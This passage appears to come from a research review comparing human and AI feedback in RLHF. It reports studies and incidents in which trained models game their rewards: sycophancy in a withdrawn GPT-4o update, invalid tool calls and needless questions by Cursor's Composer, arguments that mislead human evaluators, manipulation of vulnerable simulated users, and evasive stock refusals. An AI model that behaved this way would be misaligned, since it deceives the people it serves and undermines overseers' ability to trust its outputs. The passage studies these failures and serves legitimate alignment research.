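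Ziegler and colleagues noticed the copying after they saw how often labelers preferred the policy's summaries to human ones and measured how much of the text came from the source. They concluded that data quality was the main limit. They planned to collect labels in batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained.

### Trained labelers

The same group put this plan into practice the following year. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, sent labelers large batches of comparisons and retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. They changed how they worked with the labelers too:

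- New labelers went through paid training, in which they saw which summary the researchers preferred and why.
- The researchers paid by the hour, so rushing through comparisons earned nothing extra.
- Before reading the original post, labelers wrote down what they understood from each summary alone, which exposed ambiguous wording.
- Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and the researchers regularly compared their choices with their own. They dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

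When comparing two summaries, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 50% here and was 25% in the earlier project, so the two projects' figures are not directly comparable. Still, labelers now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, which had not been true before. Collecting about 65,000 comparisons took thousands of hours of labeling. Some later developers replaced much of this work with labels from AI judges.

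Reinforcement learning no longer caused a large increase in copying. On Reddit posts, 46.0% of the word pairs in the larger policy's summaries also appeared in the same order in the post, down from 48.9% before reinforcement learning. The smaller policy's overlap rose slightly, from 49.0% to 53.3%. But better labeling may not be the main reason. The policies also began from a model trained on human summaries, and in the earlier experiments that change alone had cut copying of whole Reddit sentences from 71% to 6%. Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and filtered the posts, and they ran no arm that kept the old labeling process while changing everything else.

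Better labels did not prevent overoptimization. The researchers trained several policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made the reward model's predictions negatively correlated with the labelers' approval. Sample summaries from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250, compared with 14 for the larger of the final policies, were long and odd but still gave the gist of the post.

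The reward model also overvalued length. Labelers had edited some summaries to improve them, and the researchers checked how often the larger reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit made the summary longer, the model did so 89% of the time, about as often as people preferred the improved version. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63–66% of the time. The labelers also had some preference for length. Correcting for it lowered the rate at which they preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones by about five points, to roughly 65%.

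Other errors came from the reward model alone. The researchers added the sentence "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not usually ask for advice. The smaller reward model preferred the altered version about two-thirds of the time. Roughly two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships, so the model had probably learned that a good summary often ends with a request for advice. The larger model made this mistake a quarter of the time.

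### Thumbs-up rewards in ChatGPT

Companies that run chatbots can collect labels from their users at almost no cost. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. This was not a controlled experiment, because the update changed how training used feedback, memory of past conversations and recent data all at once, and OpenAI published no version that differed only in the reward.

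OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

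OpenAI's tests before release did not catch this. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results and released the update on April 24 and 25. Over the weekend, it saw from early use and user feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

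The user trial was a poor check because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. It used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and people's preferences between two responses, so a policy that had learned to win approval would do well in it. The expert testers' judgments came closest to an independent gold measure.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a launch even when the metrics looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback for answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

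The fault lay partly in the judgment of users, who approved of responses that may have been bad for them, and partly with OpenAI, which chose what to ask users and how much weight to give their answers. Measuring how much each contributed would require an experiment that changes only the user signal, which is easier with simulated users than with real ones.

### Faults in how the signal is recorded

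A policy can also learn bad behaviour from labels that are all correct. Ziegler and colleagues describe a run in which a programming change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Labelers were giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, as instructed, so the reversed reward was highest for that text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. A reversed reward would normally lead to gibberish, but the same error also reversed the KL penalty, which kept the language fluent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training when something looks wrong.

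Cursor has reported two subtler cases. It makes a code editor with a built-in AI model, Composer, which can read files, run commands and edit code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer on its users' behaviour. The company releases a version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and releases it again, as often as every five hours. The report covers a single product in continuous training, with no matching arm trained on another reward.

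One fault involved tool calls, the structured requests Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor's system discarded any example that contained an invalid call, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and that Composer succeeds at a certain kind of task one time in five. A real attempt then receives −0.6 on average, while an invalid call brings no penalty.

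Discarded examples cannot be rewarded directly, so the habit of making broken calls probably grew indirectly. Each failed attempt makes honest attempts at similar tasks less likely, which makes every other response, including a broken call, relatively more likely. Jackson and colleagues describe the behaviour as deliberate, but this process would produce it without intention. They do not say how they noticed it. They fixed it by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. User misjudgment did not cause the problem, because no judgment of these examples reached training.

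The other fault in the reward signal involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower its reward, but asking a question instead could not. Composer learned to ask questions when an edit looked risky. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is unclear, but the reward did not measure whether a question was necessary or discourage asking too often, so the share of responses with edits kept falling. Cursor monitors that share, noticed the drop and changed the reward function until the share stabilized.

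Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder in live training than in simulation, because users who need to get work done will complain when the model cheats. This depends on users noticing the problem and on their complaints affecting the reward. In the broken-call case, the system discarded the evidence, and many ChatGPT users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o.

Cursor's own evidence of improvement has a similar weakness. In a trial with users of Composer 1.5, the measure of how often its edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. A model could also raise the first figure by avoiding risky edits, so that figure is only informative alongside the editing rate.

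## Human approval compared with checked correctness

OpenAI and Cursor had no answer key for their users' requests, so they could not count how many of the approved responses were wrong. Wen and colleagues used two tasks with answer keys, reading comprehension and programming, and asked people to judge a policy's answers before and after training. They could then compare both the training reward and human approval with correctness.

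### Two tasks with an answer key

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The researchers kept two options per question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of algorithm exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

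Both starting policies had 7 billion parameters. For reading, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, a Meta model, on 531 example answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder on reference solutions to 2,148 problems. They then trained the policies with PPO on one of three rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model, trained on 8,525 human verdicts on answers and their arguments.
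- Also for reading, a general reward model, trained on 38,716 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies to their own prompts.
- For programming, a pass on the problem's two simplest tests, meaning the two that the largest number of the starting policy's programs passed.

People did not supply any of these rewards during training. The two reading rewards imitate earlier human judgments, while the programming reward is a weak rule-based verifier. The researchers justify the verifier by its similarity to human judgment. Its verdicts correlated with those of the human evaluators at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the evaluators themselves. The full set of tests correlated less with the evaluators' verdicts, at 0.49.

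The evaluators judged the finished policies. For reading, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in that time, so they had to skim. For programming, ten university students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, then dropped those who did badly in a trial phase, for example by agreeing with every argument. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgments and did not know which policy had written an answer.

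### What the evaluators accepted

On 250 questions per task, approval rose under all three rewards, while correctness hardly improved.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming, two simplest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
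| Evaluators' false-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that the false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. These are percentage-point increases, from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS. The relative increases are about 59% and 62%. The QuALITY figure is for the task-specific reward model; with the general reward model, the rise was 23.5 points. Wen and colleagues calculated these rates only on questions that both the starting and the trained policy got wrong, so the rise cannot come from the trained policy failing on different questions.

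With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

Most evaluators, between 71% and 90% depending on the reward, made more mistakes with the trained policy than with the starting one. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten evaluators (p = 0.049). The evaluators did not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both policies and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds compared with 540).

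### How the wrong answers became convincing

On the reading task, both policies invented evidence, but the starting policy's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained policy defended one wrong answer, about the funding of open-access journals, with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. An evaluator agreed with the answer and cited the statistics as a reason. The starting policy also tended to contradict itself, and in one case it defended option A but finished with option B. The trained policy usually argued for one option throughout.

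On the programming task, the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests. The starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained policy's program passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests and the starting policy's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught only the starting policy's error. The trained policy also wrote code with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators could not easily find mistakes by reading it and had to rely on their tests.

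The reward probably explains much of this. Training on the two simplest tests favours programs that work on simple inputs, even if they fail on harder ones, and evaluators tend to try simple inputs.

The researchers also tested whether a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could detect the policy's faulty programs. An earlier probe had scored 99.3% at detecting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, where guessing scores 50%. On the policy trained here, the best probe the researchers could build did little better than guessing.

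An additional arm provides the most direct evidence about the reward. Wen and colleagues trained the same starting policies on correctness, using the answer key for reading and the full set of tests for programming, and evaluated them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it did with the reward that imitated human judgment. In programming, the evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program worked. The reading result is harder to interpret because the reward covered only the choice of answer, not the quality of the argument. The policy's arguments were weak and left many evaluators unsure, which may explain part of the difference in false positives.

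### A reward model that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) found a serious flaw in the reading experiment when they reran its code. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could reward only how convincing an answer sounded, not whether it was right. The policy received only the beginning of the story, cut at 482 tokens. GPT-4o rated 86–88% of these shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question.

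A policy that lacks the information to answer correctly can hardly raise its reward except by arguing better. Another odd result from Chandna and colleagues fits this explanation. The published starting policy chose option B 88.5% of the time, and their retrained versions chose it about 98% of the time.

They first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model, in which the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take much longer inputs, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer, with the reward model's prompt revised to match. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

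This does not show that the missing text alone caused the original result. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So changing the model and prompts was enough to remove the decline, but the policy needed the full story to learn the task. They didn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The problem was milder in programming. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a policy on this task or on the task-specific reading reward, and they did not repeat the human evaluations. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the size of the effect in the paper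 is weak evidence about ordinary training.

The version of their critique on LessWrong, an online forum, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say the flaws in the reward models were intended to simulate flawed supervision. They never prompted the policy to deceive, gave it no deceptive examples to imitate, and did not reward deception directly. They also argue that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that real evaluators with little time cannot check a long article either.

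The reward model is only partly comparable to hurried people, because the paper's human evaluators had the passage and three minutes to search it, while the reward model did not have the passage. The human judges whose verdicts trained the task-specific model also lacked the full story, but according to the critique they had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The paper presents its setup as a standard pipeline and does not mention the missing text.

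The dispute has little effect on the human measurements. Evaluators who had the passage accepted more wrong answers after training, so skill at convincing a reward model can carry over to people. The reading experiment cannot show how often a policy would learn to mislead if it could answer the questions and the reward model could check its answers. The programming result is better supported, but its reward came from two tests chosen to resemble human checking. Neither experiment measured what a policy learns from live human judgments.

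### Users who can be manipulated

A policy often has information about chatbot users that it lacks about paid evaluators, such as what they have just written about their lives. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a policy can use this information to win approval. Carroll is also one of the three critics of the reading experiment.

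The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter Meta chat model that already avoided most harmful responses. In place of real users, another language model played the user and rated the policy's replies. The training method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), learns from single responses marked as good or bad, like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the policy talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially high or low ratings. They then repeated the process with the updated policy.

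The researchers simulated four kinds of conversation. Users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and wanted encouragement; asked for help with a booking that then failed; asked whether to try something harmful; or raised a political topic. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the policy learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had gone through, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views.

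Such users are unlikely to be typical, so Williams and colleagues varied the share of manipulable users in the conversations about temptation. The background text implied that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and their simulated ratings rewarded encouragement. The other users were presented as independent, and their ratings rewarded sound advice. With only 2% of users open to manipulation, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and continued to give appropriate advice to everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening at smaller shares, and it did not depend on describing the manipulable users as gullible.

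An example with invented numbers shows why a small share of manipulable users is enough for a policy to learn to treat them differently. Suppose that 2% of users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, and the rest do the opposite. A policy that gives everyone sound advice earns an average reward of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, while a policy that tells the groups apart and gives each what it prefers earns 1.00. The extra reward is small, but earning it doesn't lower the other users' ratings, because their conversations don't change. Average behavior across all conversations therefore hardly changes. On published tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the policy trained with 2% manipulable users scored about the same as the starting model.

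Paid evaluators are harder to target in this way, since the policy usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer and can only learn tricks that work on evaluators in general. Williams and colleagues therefore expected policies to game users more than they game paid evaluators, and cited the reading and programming experiments as support for their results. The later critique weakens that support.

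### Safety data and filters

The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, they mixed standard safety data (human-labeled examples of good and bad responses) into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the policy's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

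The second remedy was an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, which screened the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions:

- a plain instruction to identify harmful behaviour;
- an instruction with a list of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 removed;
- the plain instruction again, but with the rejected conversations kept as examples of what not to do.

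Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking conversations, it stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy began talking users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel to New York in such weather. Users discover a false confirmation when they have no ticket, but those who were talked out of booking may never learn that the booking failed.

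The filter failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice conversations, it missed much of the subtler manipulation. In the conversations about temptation and politics, it removed most of the harmful examples, but the policy still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini both to filter the examples and to measure most kinds of harm in the finished policies, so both steps may have missed the same things.

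The same pattern appeared with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But the researchers wrote the weakness into the simulated users, so the experiment shows that a policy can find a small group of exploitable raters and adapt to them, not how many real people would rate harmful replies highly. The simulated ratings in the advice conversations are especially artificial, because users who took the harmful step always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues did not run a trial with real users because of the cost and the ethical problem of repeatedly exposing vulnerable people to manipulative chatbots. OpenAI trained the withdrawn GPT-4o update partly on real users' ratings, but it did not report whether the model treated some users differently from others.

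### Ratings before and after the outcome

A user who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences the guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied only what the rater knew about the outcome. In its main setting, a shopping assistant could see the features of three products, such as a television's resolution, while a simulated customer had to ask about them. In one arm, the customer chose a product and judged the assistant immediately. In another, the customer learned something about how the purchase turned out before judging. Both arms trained on the customer's preferences between pairs of conversations.

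The gold measure was the value of the purchase. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the feature they needed, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price they paid. A customer who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800 would score 0.8.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while the value of the purchases fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. With ratings given after the outcome, both satisfaction and value rose, and the assistant said that none of the televisions had 8K. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar split between ratings and honesty. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received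 the top rating, but in a shopping test the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. That study compares the model before and after training, with no arm trained on another reward.

Liang and colleagues also ran an online study with real people, who were more satisfied and made better purchases with the assistant trained on ratings given after the outcome. These people only tested the finished assistants, while the training ratings came from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger Meta model playing the customer. The experiment therefore shows the effect of when a rater judges, but it doesn't compare human raters with AI ones.

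## Human labels compared with AI labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024; first released in 2023) compares reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers had human and AI raters label the same pairs of responses, then trained one copy of a policy on each set of labels. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation and holding a harmless one.

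### One set of pairs, two sets of labels

All the models came from Google's PaLM 2 family. The policy and the reward models started as copies of PaLM 2 Extra-Small. The labeler was PaLM 2 Large, which had been trained to follow instructions but had not gone through reinforcement learning.

Lee and colleagues used existing human labels. For summaries, these were 92,000 comparisons from OpenAI's summarization project. For conversations, they came from two datasets from the AI company Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harm, with more than 40,000 training pairs each. PaLM 2 Large labeled the same pairs again, so the two arms of the experiment used the same responses and differed in whether people or the model had labeled them.

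For each pair, the labeler received instructions, the post or conversation, the two responses numbered 1 and 2, and a closing line such as "Preferred Summary=". The researchers took the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token, rather than a written verdict, and rescaled them to add up to 1. Unlike a plain "1", a label of 0.6 to 0.4 gives the reward model information about how close the choice was.

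Language models often favour a response because of its position. When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always the second. So the researchers queried the labeler in both orders and averaged the answers. Suppose a labeler that favours second place gives summary A 0.9 when A comes second, and gives summary B 0.8 when B comes second, leaving 0.2 for A. A's average is then 0.55. Most of the position preference cancels out, leaving a slight preference for A.

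Lee and colleagues tried several prompts for the AI labeler and kept the one whose choices agreed most often with the human labels, so the AI-label arm still depended on human labels. Agreement reached 78.0% for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harm. They compare the 78.0% with the 73–77% agreement among people in the OpenAI project, but they kept only summary pairs on which the human labeler was confident, which makes agreement easier.

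Both arms then used the same reinforcement learning algorithm (REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO), KL penalty and number of passes through the data. The one difference in setup was the starting checkpoint of the summarization reward models. The AI-label model started from the policy's own fine-tuned checkpoint and the human-label model from plain PaLM 2 Extra-Small, because each was more accurate that way. This choice changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

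### What people preferred

New human evaluators ranked responses from the two trained policies and from the baseline, the policy before reinforcement learning. Three people assessed each of about 2,000 sets of responses. For harmlessness, the evaluators judged every response separately, because many were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

| | As rated | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
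| **Summaries** | | |
| AI labels preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 47% |
| **Helpful conversation** | | |
| AI labels preferred to baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels preferred to baseline | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 52% | 50% |
| **Responses rated harmless** | | |
| AI labels | 88% | 91% |
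| Human labels | 76% | 78% |
| Baseline | 64% | 64% |

Neither head-to-head result differs significantly from an even split, but the difference in harmlessness is significant. AI labels therefore did as well as human labels on two tasks and better on the third. Lee and colleagues also estimate that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67 at the time.

The harmlessness result warrants some caution because a policy that refuses every request would always be rated harmless, and the researchers did not report how helpful the policies trained for harmlessness remained.

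Length explains part of the gain on summaries. Summaries averaged 164 characters with AI labels and 161 with human labels, compared with 132 for the baseline. To estimate how people would choose between summaries of equal length, the researchers fitted a curve that predicts the evaluators' choice from the ratio of the two lengths, and took its value at a ratio of 1. This correction lowered the win rate against the baseline by about 12 points in both cases, from 71% to 59% with AI labels and from 73% to 61% with human labels. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label led to a meaningful improvement over the baseline after the researchers corrected for length.

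The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels, with 74.2% accuracy against 79.3% on summaries and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpfulness. Yet the resulting policies performed about equally well. A smaller test had a similar result. The researchers trained two summarization policies on AI labels from different prompts. The labels that agreed with people slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%) produced a less accurate reward model (74.2% against 77.9%), but evaluators preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. That policy was trained with the same recipe as the one in the main experiment but beat the baseline 67% of the time instead of 71%, so gaps of a few points between evaluations mean little.

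### Smaller labelers, direct scores and mixed labels

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy it labeled for. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, the labels agreed with people only 62.7% of the time. Evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% when PaLM 2 Large supplied the labels. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and both rates were 59% after correcting for length.

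The researchers also tried having the labeler score each response during training, without a reward model, which goes out of date as the policy changes. The labeler rates a response from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeler gives to each. If it gives 50% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 20% to a 6, the average is 7.1. The researchers then rescaled these averages to run from −1 to 1.

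With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge, direct scoring beat the baseline on summaries 74% of the time. It beat the policy trained with a reward model and a labeler of the same size 60% of the time, or 56% after the length correction. Only the reward function differed between those two policies, so the comparison is fairly well controlled. The gain may come from avoiding the reward model's learning errors, avoiding outdated judgments, or both, but the researchers did not separate these effects.

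On helpful conversation, direct scoring beat the baseline 66% of the time, although the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. The model could evidently recognize better answers than it usually wrote. But direct scoring has no reward model between the judge and the policy, so the policy can exploit the judge's mistakes directly. Lee and colleagues evaluated the results only by human preference.

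Mixing human and AI labels did not help. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large label additional summary pairs and trained a reward model on these together with the human labels. The resulting policy beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, and the two policies tied when compared directly. The researchers suggest other ways to combine the labels, such as training on AI labels first and refining the policy with human ones, or using many more AI labels than human ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes newer work that combines many biased AI labels with a small set of good human ones.

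### Whether reinforcement learning explains the gain

A large improvement over the baseline may be due as much to a weak baseline as to the labels. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined this in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. Many developers at the time fine-tuned a model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then continued training it on preferences from GPT-4. Part of the improvement from the second step might come from GPT-4 being a better model than GPT-3.5, in which case fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers could produce the same gain.

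The researchers started with open models from several families and used the same set of user prompts throughout. In the AI-feedback arm, a model first learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each of the remaining 90%, GPT-4 chose between an answer from the model and one from GPT-3.5, and the researchers trained the model on these preferences with DPO. In the imitation arms, the model learned to imitate either GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. The researchers scored each trained model by how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions.

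Training on GPT-4's feedback usually raised the win rate by more than 10 points over imitating GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every starting model. When the models imitated GPT-4 in the first step too, the feedback added little or nothing. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4. The same model with the same prompt supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, which should have favoured the models trained on feedback.

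A toy problem with 100 possible answers illustrates a possible reason. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. A student that copies the teacher ends up near the teacher's level. A student that learns from comparisons between its own answers also improves, but hardly any of those answers are as good as the teacher's, so training has few answers of that quality to reinforce.

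Their experiments also showed that the choice of starting model affected the win rate far more than the choice of preference pairs. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of the time after training on preferences between its own answers and 68.5% after training on preferences between answers from Llama 7B. Llama 7B won 45.0% of the time with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's.

In the Google experiment, the policy may also have gained from the skill of a larger labeler. Policies trained with a labeler of their own size still clearly beat the baseline, which suggests that this was not the whole explanation. But Lee and colleagues did not train a policy to imitate PaLM 2 Large's summaries, so their results do not show whether that would have worked as well. This problem affects the comparison between human and AI labels less, because both policies started from the same baseline.

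Sharma and colleagues had no human-label arm, and they warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognize a detailed, well-informed answer than to write one, so human comparisons can teach a model things that human demonstrations lack. But for a language model, writing a good answer may be no harder than judging one.

### Equal preference and equal gaming

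The Google experiment, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still cites as evidence that AI labels can match human ones on summaries and dialogue, measured which responses people liked. Two policies can be equally popular but exploit their rewards to different degrees. Suppose one policy adds an invented detail to 20% of its summaries and the other never does. If evaluators don't notice the invented details and the summaries are otherwise equally good, the evaluators will split evenly, although the first policy is much less accurate.

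Using human evaluators probably favoured the human-label arm, because other people are likely to miss the same errors as the original labelers. The way the researchers picked the final policies may have favoured the AI-label arm. For each run, they took four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare their responses with the baseline's, read about a dozen examples and kept the best checkpoint. The published figures therefore come from policies that had passed a check for obvious damage. Lee and colleagues did not report how human approval changed as the reward rose, so the results cannot show when either arm began to overoptimize.

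The researchers noticed one possible sign of reward hacking. Summaries from both trained policies often ended with extra periods or spaces. They removed these with a program before the human evaluation so that evaluators could concentrate on the content. They did not report whether one policy did this more often than the other.

They also read summaries from both arms side by side. Many were similar, but some errors seemed to differ:

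- **Human labels:** some summaries contained plausible details that were not in the post. One gave the author's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied.
- **AI labels:** some summaries were less fluent, with run-on sentences. Several ended with "How do I get over this?" although the post had not asked that.

The closing question resembles an error Stiennon and colleagues found on the same kind of Reddit post, where a reward model trained on human labels preferred summaries that added "What should I do?". This habit may therefore come partly from the posts and the reward model, whoever supplies the labels. The policy trained on AI labels also made factual errors. In one example, the post's author had paid 5,000kr for a computer and about 2,000kr for a monitor, but the policy's summary said the computer cost 7,000kr.

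The researchers tested these impressions by having people rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which policy wrote each summary. The differences were not statistically significant, but with so few summaries, the test could have missed a moderate difference in how often each policy invented facts.

### Over-training against AI labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had already trained a policy on AI labels long enough to see what went wrong. The title refers to the short list of written principles, or constitution, that guides the labeler. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would also help with harmful requests. It answered such requests, criticized its own answers according to a principle and rewrote them. A model fine-tuned on the rewritten answers became the starting policy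 for reinforcement learning.

In the next stage, the policy wrote two answers to a harmful prompt, and another language model chose the less harmful one according to one of 16 principles, picked at random. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. As a baseline, they also trained policies on human labels for both harm and helpfulness. The largest models had 52 billion parameters.

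Crowdworkers rated the AI-label policies as less harmful than the human-label ones at a given level of helpfulness. But with too much training, the AI-label policies became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea, then told the questioner they were valued and worthy. Bai and colleagues call this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. They give examples but don't report how often it happened.

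Several changes seemed to help, judging by the researchers' reading of the responses. They rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 principles instead of one. They also limited how confident the labels could be. When the labeler reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were usually near 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and a range of 40% to 60% helped more.

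The usual link between preferences and scores may explain this. A 99% preference corresponds to a score difference of about 4.6 points, and a 60% preference to about 0.4. Overconfident labels therefore train the reward model to give similar answers very different scores, and the policy gets much more reward by moving further in the favoured direction.

The policy trained on human labels for harm failed in a different way, becoming evasive and giving canned replies such as "I can't answer that". The crowdworkers who supplied those labels had chosen the less harmful response, and a refusal to engage is harmless. Stock reassurance and stock refusal each satisfied the labeler because of what that labeler had been asked to prefer.

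This was not a clean test of human labels against AI labels. The AI-label policies started from the model fine-tuned on rewritten answers, while the human-label policies started from a plain language model. For the final comparison, the researchers also told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. They had collected the human labels before adding that instruction, but had designed the AI-label method to avoid evasion.

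The change in instructions strongly affected how the human-label policy appeared to develop. Its harmlessness score in the crowdworkers' comparisons fell late in training, which Bai and colleagues attribute to growing evasiveness. But the same policy became steadily less harmful on a separate scale of absolute harm from 0 to 4, which did not account for evasion.

### Noise, bias and overoptimization

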